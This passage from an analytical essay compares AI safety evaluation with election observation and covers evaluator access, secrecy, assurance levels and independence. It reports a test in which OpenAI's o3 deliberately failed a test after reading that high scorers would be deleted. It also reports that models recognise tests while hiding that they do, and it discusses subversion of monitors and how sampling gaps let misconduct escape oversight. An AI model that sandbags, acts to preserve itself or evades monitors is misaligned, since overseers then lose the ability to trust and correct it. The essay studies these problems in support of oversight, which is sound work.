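More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed limits on such secrecy in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked evaluators to disclose their methods and findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. Developers could redact a report only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter.

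Like ODIHR, some evaluators already publish a standing procedure. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, has published principles and practices it follows in every assessment. An evaluator could combine such a procedure with delayed disclosure. It would publish its verdict and scoring rule immediately, then release its questions a year later, once it had retired them. Until then, the audience would have proof that the questions existed before the test but could not judge them.

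### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may hide a dangerous ability or behave better than it would in real use. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

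Awareness of being tested is becoming more common and harder to detect. O'Brien cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. This weakens evaluators' main way of detecting awareness, which is reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Apollo Research (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark had also written that they might be in a test.

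Apollo's preliminary testing of Opus 4.6 found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it had learned much about the model's alignment, meaning whether its goals match its developer's. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo as concluding that learning more would take "substantial further experiments". If Apollo had reported only the absence of misbehaviour, it would have falsely reassured its audience.

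The Bayesian model of belief gives a rough idea of how much weaker a clean result is as evidence when a model can recognise the test. The unbiased monitor's clean report multiplied the odds of compliance by 9.5. If a badly behaved model has an 80% chance of recognising the test and always behaves well when it does, the detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.18 and the multiplier falls to 1.2. An audience that started with a 50% belief in compliance would then move only to 54%. A report of a violation also becomes weaker evidence, multiplying the odds of a violation by 3.6 instead of 18, but it is still much stronger evidence than a clean report.

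That is close to the worst case, since a model that recognises a test does not always change its behaviour. The calculation also assumes that the model recognises either the whole test or none of it. If it recognised each scenario separately, with the same 80% chance, the evaluator could make up the loss by running five times as many scenarios. Real tests probably fall between these two cases, because scenarios by the same evaluator tend to share the features that reveal them as tests.

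Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It argues that searching hard for inputs that make a model do something very bad might provide strong evidence that the model is scheming (secretly working against its developers), but is unlikely to provide very strong evidence that it isn't.

A hash commitment keeps the questions from the developer before the test, but it doesn't hide the test from the model, which has to read the questions during it. Polling officials likewise see election observers walk in. ODIHR tells its observers to stay longer or come back when they have concerns about a polling station. The equivalent for AI is to examine what models do in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

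### Apollo Research's claim-based design

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes a way to do this. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. The paper argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and many depend on the company's own controls as much as on the model.

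Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives evaluators inside a company the job of verifying or falsifying the developer's own safety claims. The approach borrows from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. The developer has to commit to a claim that could prove false, and the public knows what the evaluator tried to disprove.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the approach to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. The table lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence, each with an example of a finding that would count against it. The examples are not taken from Apollo.

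| What the developer claims | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | Training tasks in which the model earned a higher score by disabling a check |
| Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, suggest no tendency towards subversion | A scenario in which the model repeatedly tries to weaken its monitor |
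| The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally | A log of one such attempt |
| The company would detect subversive reasoning | A planted example of such reasoning that the company's monitors miss |

Evaluation awareness mainly threatens the second claim. The first and third rest on records of training and real work. The third also depends on the fourth, because clean logs are weak evidence if the monitors reading them miss subversive reasoning.

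The word "never" also makes the third claim hard to confirm. Suppose an evaluator reads a random 10% of the logs. If the model attempted subversion 30 times, the evaluator has a 4% chance of missing every attempt, but if it tried once, the chance of missing it is 90%. Sampling can therefore show that subversion was rare, but not that it never happened. The evaluator could at least commit in advance to the rule for choosing logs and keep the selection secret until the developer has handed over the full set.

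monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, extended the design to the AI systems that watch a developer's other AI systems. Among their six claims are that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect a model operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, so a hidden flaw in a model might also affect the system that is supposed to catch it.

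A first trial is under way. Apollo Research announced in November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, examining four areas that correspond to the four claims. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This permission resembles the Declaration's rule that a mission with a narrow remit must announce it, and it matters because Apollo has only "scoped" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the trial but objected that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

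### Whether the test was any good

A test can be useless even if its fingerprint matches. An evaluator could commit to 300 scenarios in which sabotage is impossible, run them exactly as promised and truthfully report no sabotage.

The objection is right about what the mathematics proves, but it is weaker once the evaluator opens the scenarios. Critics can then read them and complain that the test was too easy, and the commitment guarantees that this is the test the model took. Without the commitment, an evaluator could run an easy test and show critics a hard one.

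An evaluator that wants to reuse its scenarios can open some and keep the rest secret, because each has its own fingerprint. Suppose a fifth of the 300 scenarios are worthless and the evaluator opens 30 at random. The chance that all 30 look sound is about 0.1%. The evaluator must not control the draw, but a developer and its rival can run it without trusting each other. Each commits to a secret number before either number is revealed, and the sum determines which scenarios to open, so neither party can steer the result. A party that refuses to reveal its number should lose its right to object to the test.

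Reading the scenarios may still not settle whether they measure the right thing. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposed treating safety tests like other scientific experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Experiments often include a control, a case where the answer is already known. An evaluator could create one by running its scenarios on a model deliberately trained to commit sabotage. If the test missed the sabotage, a clean result on another model would offer little reassurance. Detecting the sabotage would be less conclusive, since a model trained to misbehave for an experiment may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so by accident.

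*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to identify and openly justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For example, a developer might assume that it has considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are a fair substitute for the real danger, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. An evaluator could publish a list of these assumptions along with its fingerprints, so that critics could challenge them before anyone knew the result.

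Barnett and Thiergart also want regulators to halt development when a developer cannot adequately justify its assumptions, even if the test found nothing wrong. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator who agreed with them would have to stop much of AI development now. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still refuse to count a clean result as proof of safety until the developer had defended the test.

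## Who is let in, and what they may see

Even a well-designed test covers only what the evaluator can access. Election authorities deal with this by admitting several kinds of observers to the same polling stations, so no single observer has to be acceptable to everyone.

### Party agents, citizens and foreigners

Candidates and parties appoint party agents to protect their interests. Agents' rights vary by country, but agents can usually watch the voting and the count, object to what officials do, sign the results form and take away a copy. Citizen observers represent no contestant but can watch a station for as long as agents can. An international observer's half-hour visit covers about 4% of a twelve-hour voting day, so a mission has to visit many stations.

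Party agents are openly biased, which would normally disqualify a monitor, but this does less harm here because their biases conflict. If officials add 50 votes for the governing party, that party's agent may well keep quiet, but the opposition's agent has a strong reason to complain. When the opposition later reads the results form, it has to trust only its own agent, not the officials, the governing party or the foreign observers. The governing party can accept the same form on the word of its own agent, so the two parties can agree on a count even if they would never agree on a monitor.

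The arrangement can also work when some agents are unreliable. Suppose each opposition agent has a 20% chance of being absent, bribed or inattentive. If these lapses were independent, the chance that fraud at ten stations would go unnoticed at all ten would be about one in ten million. In practice, a cheating party would look for stations where the opposition has no agent, and a small party may not have enough volunteers to cover every station.

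A party's representative at a polling station can be a threat to the election when no rival representative is present. *Partisan Poll Watchers and Electoral Manipulation* (Ascencio and Rueda, 2019) studied elections in the State of Mexico and found that a party tended to win a larger share of the vote at polling stations where it had representatives. The evidence suggested that the representatives were influencing the results. The parties also tended to send representatives where they expected their opponents to do the same, so Ascencio and Rueda concluded that the representatives' role was mainly protective, even though they often took part in irregularities.

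Party agents are also unconvincing witnesses to anyone outside their party, since a losing side gains from alleging fraud whether or not it happened. Citizen and international observers are more useful for settling such accusations. They are also useful when an irregularity benefits every party present, because no party agent will object to it.

### What happens when observers turn up

Susan Hyde's *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (2007) uses Armenia's 2003 presidential election to test whether the presence of observers prevents fraud or they merely record it. International observers visited roughly half of the polling stations in the first round. Hyde did not choose the stations, but the mission's staff had planned the routes without knowing how each station was likely to vote, so she treated the visits as close to random.

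In the first round, the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, won an average of 54.2% of the vote at stations that observers did not visit and 48.3% at stations that they did. His official total was just under the 50% he needed to win outright. If the unvisited stations show what would have happened everywhere without observers, the visits forced him into a runoff. In the runoff two weeks later, the gap between the two groups of stations was smaller, at about two percentage points.

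The evidence from Moscow is stronger because observers were actually assigned at random. For *Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections* (2013), Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues worked with a citizen group that sent observers to 156 of the city's 3,164 polling stations in December 2011. The governing party, United Russia, officially received 47% of the vote at stations without these observers and 36% at stations with them. The researchers treated the 11-point difference as a minimum estimate of the fraud, since officials could also have cheated in front of some observers.

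### Fraud that moves next door

Both studies compared watched stations with unwatched ones. That comparison can overstate an observer's effect if cheats move to unwatched places nearby. Suppose two neighbouring areas would each have had 60 false voter registrations, and an observer goes to one of them. False registrations there fall to 40, and ten of the 20 people turned away register next door, raising the number there to 70. Comparing the two areas would suggest that the observer had cut false registrations by 43%, but the total across both fell by only 8%, from 120 to 110.

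*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (Ichino and Schündeln, 2012) describes an experiment designed to detect this during voter registration in Ghana in 2008, when parties could transport ineligible people to registration centres. The researchers randomly chose which constituencies would have observers, then which areas within them the observers would visit. In the chosen constituencies, registration grew about one-sixth less in areas with observers than in areas without them. Some of the missing registrations seemed to have moved to nearby areas. But registration also grew less in constituencies with observers than in those without any, so the observers did prevent some of the fraud.

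Four years later, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues studied Ghana's general election (*Electoral Fraud or Violence*, 2019). They randomly assigned citizen observers to 30%, 50% or 80% of the sampled polling stations in each of 60 constituencies. They varied the share to see what happened at unobserved stations as more of the stations around them were observed. Fraud and violence both fell where observers were present. In areas that one party dominated, party activists moved fraud to stations without observers. In competitive areas they moved violence, which takes less local organisation than fraud.

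Displacement probably matters little for the Moscow estimate. Observers covered only 5% of the stations there, so even if every fraudulent vote they prevented had reappeared at the other stations, United Russia's share at those stations would have risen by only about 0.6 points. Displacement could matter more in Armenia, where observers visited half of the stations. Fraud that moved to the other half could in theory account for the whole gap, although officials there would have needed to learn of the visits in time to react.

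### Watching only some of the models

An AI developer can move misconduct out of sight more easily than a Ghanaian political party can. A single management controls all of the developer's many computers, and because the developer grants the evaluator's access, it knows exactly what the evaluator can see. If the evaluator checks only training runs above a certain size, the developer could split a large run into smaller ones. If the evaluator checks only models that are about to go on sale, the developer could keep a riskier model for its own staff.

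The first phase of METR's new work at OpenAI is limited in this way. According to the terms Mowshowitz quoted, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It may set its own priorities within that run and will see records from OpenAI's monitors. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose this scope to hide anything, and its largest run is a sensible place to start. But a clean result would apply only to that run, and a developer that expected every future assessment to cover only the largest run could hide work from METR by doing it elsewhere.

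The Ghana results suggest two remedies. One is to keep the sample secret, as observation missions do with their list of polling stations. The other is to measure the total. A mission that knows how many ballots the authorities printed can ask about missing ballots even if it watched few stations. The AI counterpart is compute accounting, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes as systematically tracking how a company uses its computing power. If the records account for 70% of a company's computing and the evaluator has seen the work behind all of that, the evaluator can ask about the remaining 30%. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically hard to do well, and that evaluators with limited access will probably have to take a company's word for its figures.

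### The September promises

Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked remotely and relied on companies to grant them access voluntarily. They therefore had to stay on the companies' "good side", according to an interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Election observers also need an invitation, but a mission that offends one government can still work in a hundred other countries, whereas an AI evaluator that offends one leading developer has only a handful of others to work with.

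In September Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic whether or not other companies did the same. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have desks and access badges and could see the company's training and safety procedures. They could also publish their main findings, including what access they did not get, without Anthropic editing them. Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Ough noted that the industry had not always completed its safety projects. OpenAI, for example, announced its Superalignment unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

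Six days after Amodei's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the conditions that would make such evaluators credible. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Besides transparency, the letter asked for four things:

- Evaluators should be independent of the companies, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on what they find.
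- Each company should admit several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators' funding should survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' data need protection.

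The letter also asked companies to let evaluators speak directly to their boards. Evaluators would then be able to tell people with power over the company about secrets that could not go into a public report. The signatories did not think embedded evaluators would be enough, and also asked companies to become more open to the public and to independent researchers.

### What OpenAI granted

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) and Transluce (a research organisation that tests AI systems). Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but it will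 publish some of them.

Having four organisations resembles the Forum's second condition, but OpenAI has given them largely separate jobs. Four party agents in a room can contradict each other because they all watch the same count. If Transluce misjudged the alignment tests, METR might not notice, because METR will be examining a training run.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) details how this access falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because employees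 "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this sort of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This is a reasonable defence of a first trial, but even with more time, the approval rule will probably still deter employees from reporting misconduct, because their employer must hear about the conversation first. Election observers, by contrast, talk even to candidates whom the authorities have disqualified.

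The pilots are also short. Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and a company could relax its safeguards once the evaluators leave. GovAI had recommended continuous assessments covering at least three areas: how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's first assessments mainly concern alignment and monitoring.

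Evaluators may get access and still have nothing they can show the public. The title of a September 2026 commentary from the think tank Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, makes this distinction. Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, for example, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and the logs are inconclusive, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI confirms it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

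### Four levels of assurance

An audience needs some way to tell how much confidence a given amount of access justifies. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. At each higher level, the evaluator sees more and has to take less on trust.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks of questioning several versions of a model, plus a little internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Any intentional concealment; systems the company did not disclose |
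| 2. Moderate | Months of partial access to the model's workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | The evaluator repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the evaluator did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years of full access to every model, with authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
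| 4. Very high | Continuous checks by several separately chosen teams, with short-notice inspections and tests of the hardware | The company is complying with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Evasion methods that nobody anticipated |

The first two levels are designed to catch mistakes and sloppiness. An evaluator at the second level still assumes that the company is not deceiving it, so a clean report does little to reassure a rival whose main worry is deliberate cheating. In the Bayesian model, the evaluator might detect 90% of careless violations but almost none of the carefully hidden ones. Brundage and colleagues accept that even a third-level audit would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high, and they suggest the fourth level for purposes such as checking cooperation between the United States and China.

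That level does not exist yet. The January paper estimated that the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, both only if significant investment began soon. It recommended the first level as a minimum for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The costs would be modest for firms of that size. The paper's very uncertain estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for the second level, and several million dollars a year for the two highest.

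Many of the authors work for organisations that carry out or promote this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for it. They were still frank about what the cheaper audits would miss.

The upper levels rely on some of the same ideas as the party-agent system. A third-level audit assumes that at least one of its several auditors is honest and competent, which is a much weaker assumption than trusting any particular one. The fourth level adds teams with "no shared dependencies", so that a single bribe or broken tool could not mislead them all. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Otherwise a company with something to hide would benefit from refusing access.

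### What METR saw and what the public saw

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 went deeper than most earlier outside work, but the public saw only part of the result. METR wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The assessment was close to the second assurance level, although METR was estimating a rate of progress, not auditing a safety claim.

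In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. But the report opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

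This is a serious reason, because if the report had explained how Anthropic was speeding up its research, rivals could have copied the methods, and the whole industry might have sped up just as Amodei was asking it to slow down. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed without seeing the redacted material.

A reader who trusts METR loses little from the redactions, because METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. A reader who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic has to rely on the published evidence, which is much less decisive. The main public measure, an index of test scores, gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, but Bot Mutiny reported that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. This reader therefore cannot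 rule out that Anthropic had hardly accelerated. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might have read it differently.

It is also unclear which way a biased evaluator would have leaned. A finding of rapid acceleration alarms a regulator but might please an investor, so it is hard to apply the rule that people should believe a friend's criticism more readily than a friend's praise.

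Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supported a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company.

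Companies do not always redact this much. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study the risk that AI agents working there might act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains part of the difference, since secrets about how to speed up research are worth more to a competitor than a list of weaknesses in internal monitoring.

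METR's terms also allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had been able to remove passages silently.

Access was useful despite the redactions, because without it nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the company's public risk report with the less definite private version that METR read. In the public report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure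 could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Letting rivals inspect each other

Searching for one evaluator that every developer accepts may be a mistake. Competitors turned down METR because of its ties to Anthropic, and they could probably find objections to any other group with enough expertise. Under a party-agent system, developers would not need to agree on an evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could each name an evaluator to work inside the other company, and each would rely mainly on the one it named.

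Musk's proposal that American and Chinese developers review each other's models extends this to the pair that trusts each other least. Outsiders would doubt a rival's accusations, so each reviewer would need to back them with evidence that others could check.

In mutual review, an engineer who spends a month among a competitor's training records might learn enough to save his or her own company a year of work, whereas a party agent who watches a vote count learns little that would help to win the next election. The developers could avoid this problem by letting reviewers only question finished models, but that version of mutual review would be the easiest to evade by displacement. It is roughly the first assurance level, which cannot detect a model the other side has kept hidden.

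One compromise is the "clean team" used in company mergers. Before two competitors merge, they often give confidential documents to a team of people who play no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest using clean teams for AI audits. For METR's report, OpenAI could name a few outside experts whom it trusts and Anthropic does not object to. They would read the redacted evidence at Anthropic's offices and tell OpenAI only whether it supported METR's conclusion. Anthropic would still take a risk, because the experts could not forget what they had read and might later work for a competitor. The risk would be greater between states, and inspections would need stronger protections than a confidentiality agreement.

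Mutual review also excludes everyone who is not a developer, and it fails if the developers collude. A legislature or public body could appoint another evaluator with the same access, whose employer would gain nothing from a violation.

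## Showing that the monitor is neutral

An evaluator that no developer appointed would still have to convince every developer that it is impartial. Outsiders cannot see impartiality, so election observers follow rules about things outsiders can check, such as who pays for a mission and who serves on it.

Under the Declaration of Principles, a mission should not take money or logistical support from the government whose election it is observing, and should disclose its funders on reasonable request. A mission may not include anyone whose political, economic or other conflicts of interest would interfere with accurate and impartial work. International missions also keep citizens of the host country off their observer teams, since those citizens have a stake in who wins. Every observer signs a pledge to follow a code of conduct that forbids wearing party colours, accepting gifts from candidates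 or showing a preference for any side, even off duty. A mission can dismiss an observer who seriously breaks the code.

These rules constrain individual observers more than the organisations that send them. The rules bar a mission from taking the host government's money but let it accept funding from a foreign government that wants the host's ruling party to win.

There is also no outside body that enforces the rules or certifies that organisations endorsing the Declaration keep to them. Endorsers can question each other at annual meetings, but fewer than half attend.

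### Zombie monitors

Governments that want a favourable verdict can therefore invite observers who will supply one. Political scientists call these observers low-quality or "zombie" monitors, meaning international observers who are neither willing nor able to report fraud. A zombie mission may consist of a few people who arrive for election day, visit hardly any polling stations and praise the vote, sometimes before the polls have closed. Many of these missions have official-sounding names and recruit well-known former politicians.

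Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020 shows how this works. The OSCE found in its 42-page final report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, called the same election "competitive, open, free" in a ten-page report. Another regional organisation, GUAM, announced that the election had met international standards, including the OSCE's own.

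*Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) measured how common low-quality election monitors have become. (Sunn Bush and Prather also ran the Tunisian experiments.) The study covered 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, excluding those in long-established industrial democracies, and identified 141 international organisations that had observed at least one. Low-quality monitors were present at about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed roughly the same over the period, and by 2020 the two kinds were about equally common.

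No list of low-quality monitors existed, so the researchers used two rough tests. An organisation was low-quality under the first test if it had not endorsed the Declaration, and under the second if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. Reports by high-quality observers averaged 43 pages.

Of the 107 organisations that had not endorsed the Declaration, 99 failed the test on reports, compared with 14 of the 34 that had. An endorsement is therefore useful evidence that a group publishes its findings, but a reader who relied on it alone would be wrong about two endorsers in five. A group's own code of conduct does not guarantee publication either. The Southern African Development Community trains its observers and has a code of conduct for them, but its member governments do not let it publish the observers' final reports.

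### Who sponsors them

Russia is the main sponsor of alternatives to Western election observers. In the early 2000s, protests brought down several post-Soviet governments after elections that OSCE observers had condemned. Russia accused Western observers of double standards and began to promote alternatives. The CIS adopted a framework for observing elections in 2002. That same year, a nominally independent group called CIS-EMO started in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod, and its reports were "virtually identical" to those of the CIS. In 2018, people affiliated with the Russian government helped create AFRIC, which has observed elections in Zimbabwe, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

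Countries with closer ties to Russia were more likely to host low-quality monitors. Sunn Bush and colleagues estimated that a country had a 42% chance of hosting one if it exported nothing to Russia and a 60% chance if it sent a quarter of its exports there. They found no such link with China. The link with Russia is a correlation, and trade may stand in for other kinds of influence. A country's level of democracy predicted this less consistently than its ties to Russia did, which fits poorly with the usual view that governments invite low-quality monitors because they plan to cheat. Some democracies host them too, perhaps to please an ally or a regional organisation.

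### What zombies do to public belief

*Zombies Ahead* explains why there might be an effect on voters, although it did not measure one. A government choosing which observers to invite can easily find out how critical each group is, while most voters cannot. The Arab League's success in Tunisia suggests that voters sometimes find a weak mission more convincing than a strong one.

A zombie election monitor can help a government without convincing many people, because it can do so by disagreeing with critical observers. Kelley Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that protest and violence after a flawed election were less likely when observers disagreed about it than when they all criticised it.

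The Bayesian model of belief gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose a voter starts out 50% sure that an election was fair, and a mission the voter trusts reports serious fraud. With the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier, the voter's belief falls to 5%. A second mission then declares the election clean. If the voter knows that it would have declared any election clean, the belief stays at 5%. If the voter thinks there is a 30% chance of that, the belief rises to 13%, and if the voter has no such suspicion, it rises to 35%. The second mission can have this effect without visiting any polling stations.

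### Why serious missions endorse bad elections

Established observers have endorsed flawed elections as well. In *D-Minus Elections* (2009), the political scientist Judith Kelley compared missions' verdicts with the irregularities at each election. Even after she accounted for how bad the irregularities were, the verdicts reflected the interests of the observers' member states and donors, and concerns other than the quality of the vote, such as violence. A mission has a reason to soften its criticism if it fears riots or wants to encourage a country's first steps towards democracy.

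These motives, some of them honourable, are harder to exclude than bribery, and a rule against taking the host's money does not address them. They resemble the motives of the mediator in Kydd's model who cares so much about peace that nobody can believe her.

Membership can have the same effect, as in the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). Sunn Bush and colleagues rated ECOWAS as able to detect fraud but generally unwilling to report it, because it is usually lenient in public towards its undemocratic members. An election expert told one of the researchers that those members typically do not let ECOWAS release its detailed final reports.

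### The argument about METR

In September 2026 critics made similar complaints about AI evaluators, mostly about METR. Some objected to its staff's personal ties to developers. Others, according to Curi, objected to its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has heavily funded AI safety. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators as a group were too close to the top companies.

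*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concluded that METR is not. Gyges' best evidence was METR's own disclosure that some METR staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the legal standard for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had dated or lived with the people they were auditing.

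Critics suspect METR of opposite biases. People who dislike effective altruism mostly worry that its supporters exaggerate the dangers of AI, which would make METR too quick to report a problem and its warnings less credible. Gyges worried that friendship would make METR too slow to report one, which would make its reassurances less credible.

METR's reply that it takes no money from the leading developers matches the Declaration's rule on host governments. It is a good answer to the charge that METR is for sale, but people at METR and the developers can be friends or share beliefs without any payment. The reply also leaves open where METR's donors invest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September open letter. It argues that the forum's twelve member organisations are tied to the industry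 through billionaires, the billionaires' foundations and staff who move back and forth. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, so even two evaluators that look separate may share connections.

AI companies and safety officials answered that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluating their models. This is a fair point about competence. Tunisians found the African Union's observers persuasive not only because they seemed unbiased, and an evaluator with no ties to the industry might not know where a training run can go wrong. But the ties are not harmless just because there is a good reason for them. A mission to Azerbaijan can recruit experienced observers from dozens of other countries,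 whereas only a few companies have trained the most advanced AI models.

ODIHR pairs election observers from different countries, and a similar practice might help here. An evaluator could send a former OpenAI employee and a former Anthropic employee to inspect either company together, and require both inspectors to sign the findings.

METR's record gives some evidence about how much its ties matter. In October 2026 it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

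Such criticism suggests that the evaluator is not captured, but the company's veto weakens this evidence. If a company blocked a harsher review, outsiders might never learn that it existed. Listing each review in a public register before the work began would remove that doubt. METR expected different terms for its later work at Anthropic.

### The pledge to hire auditors

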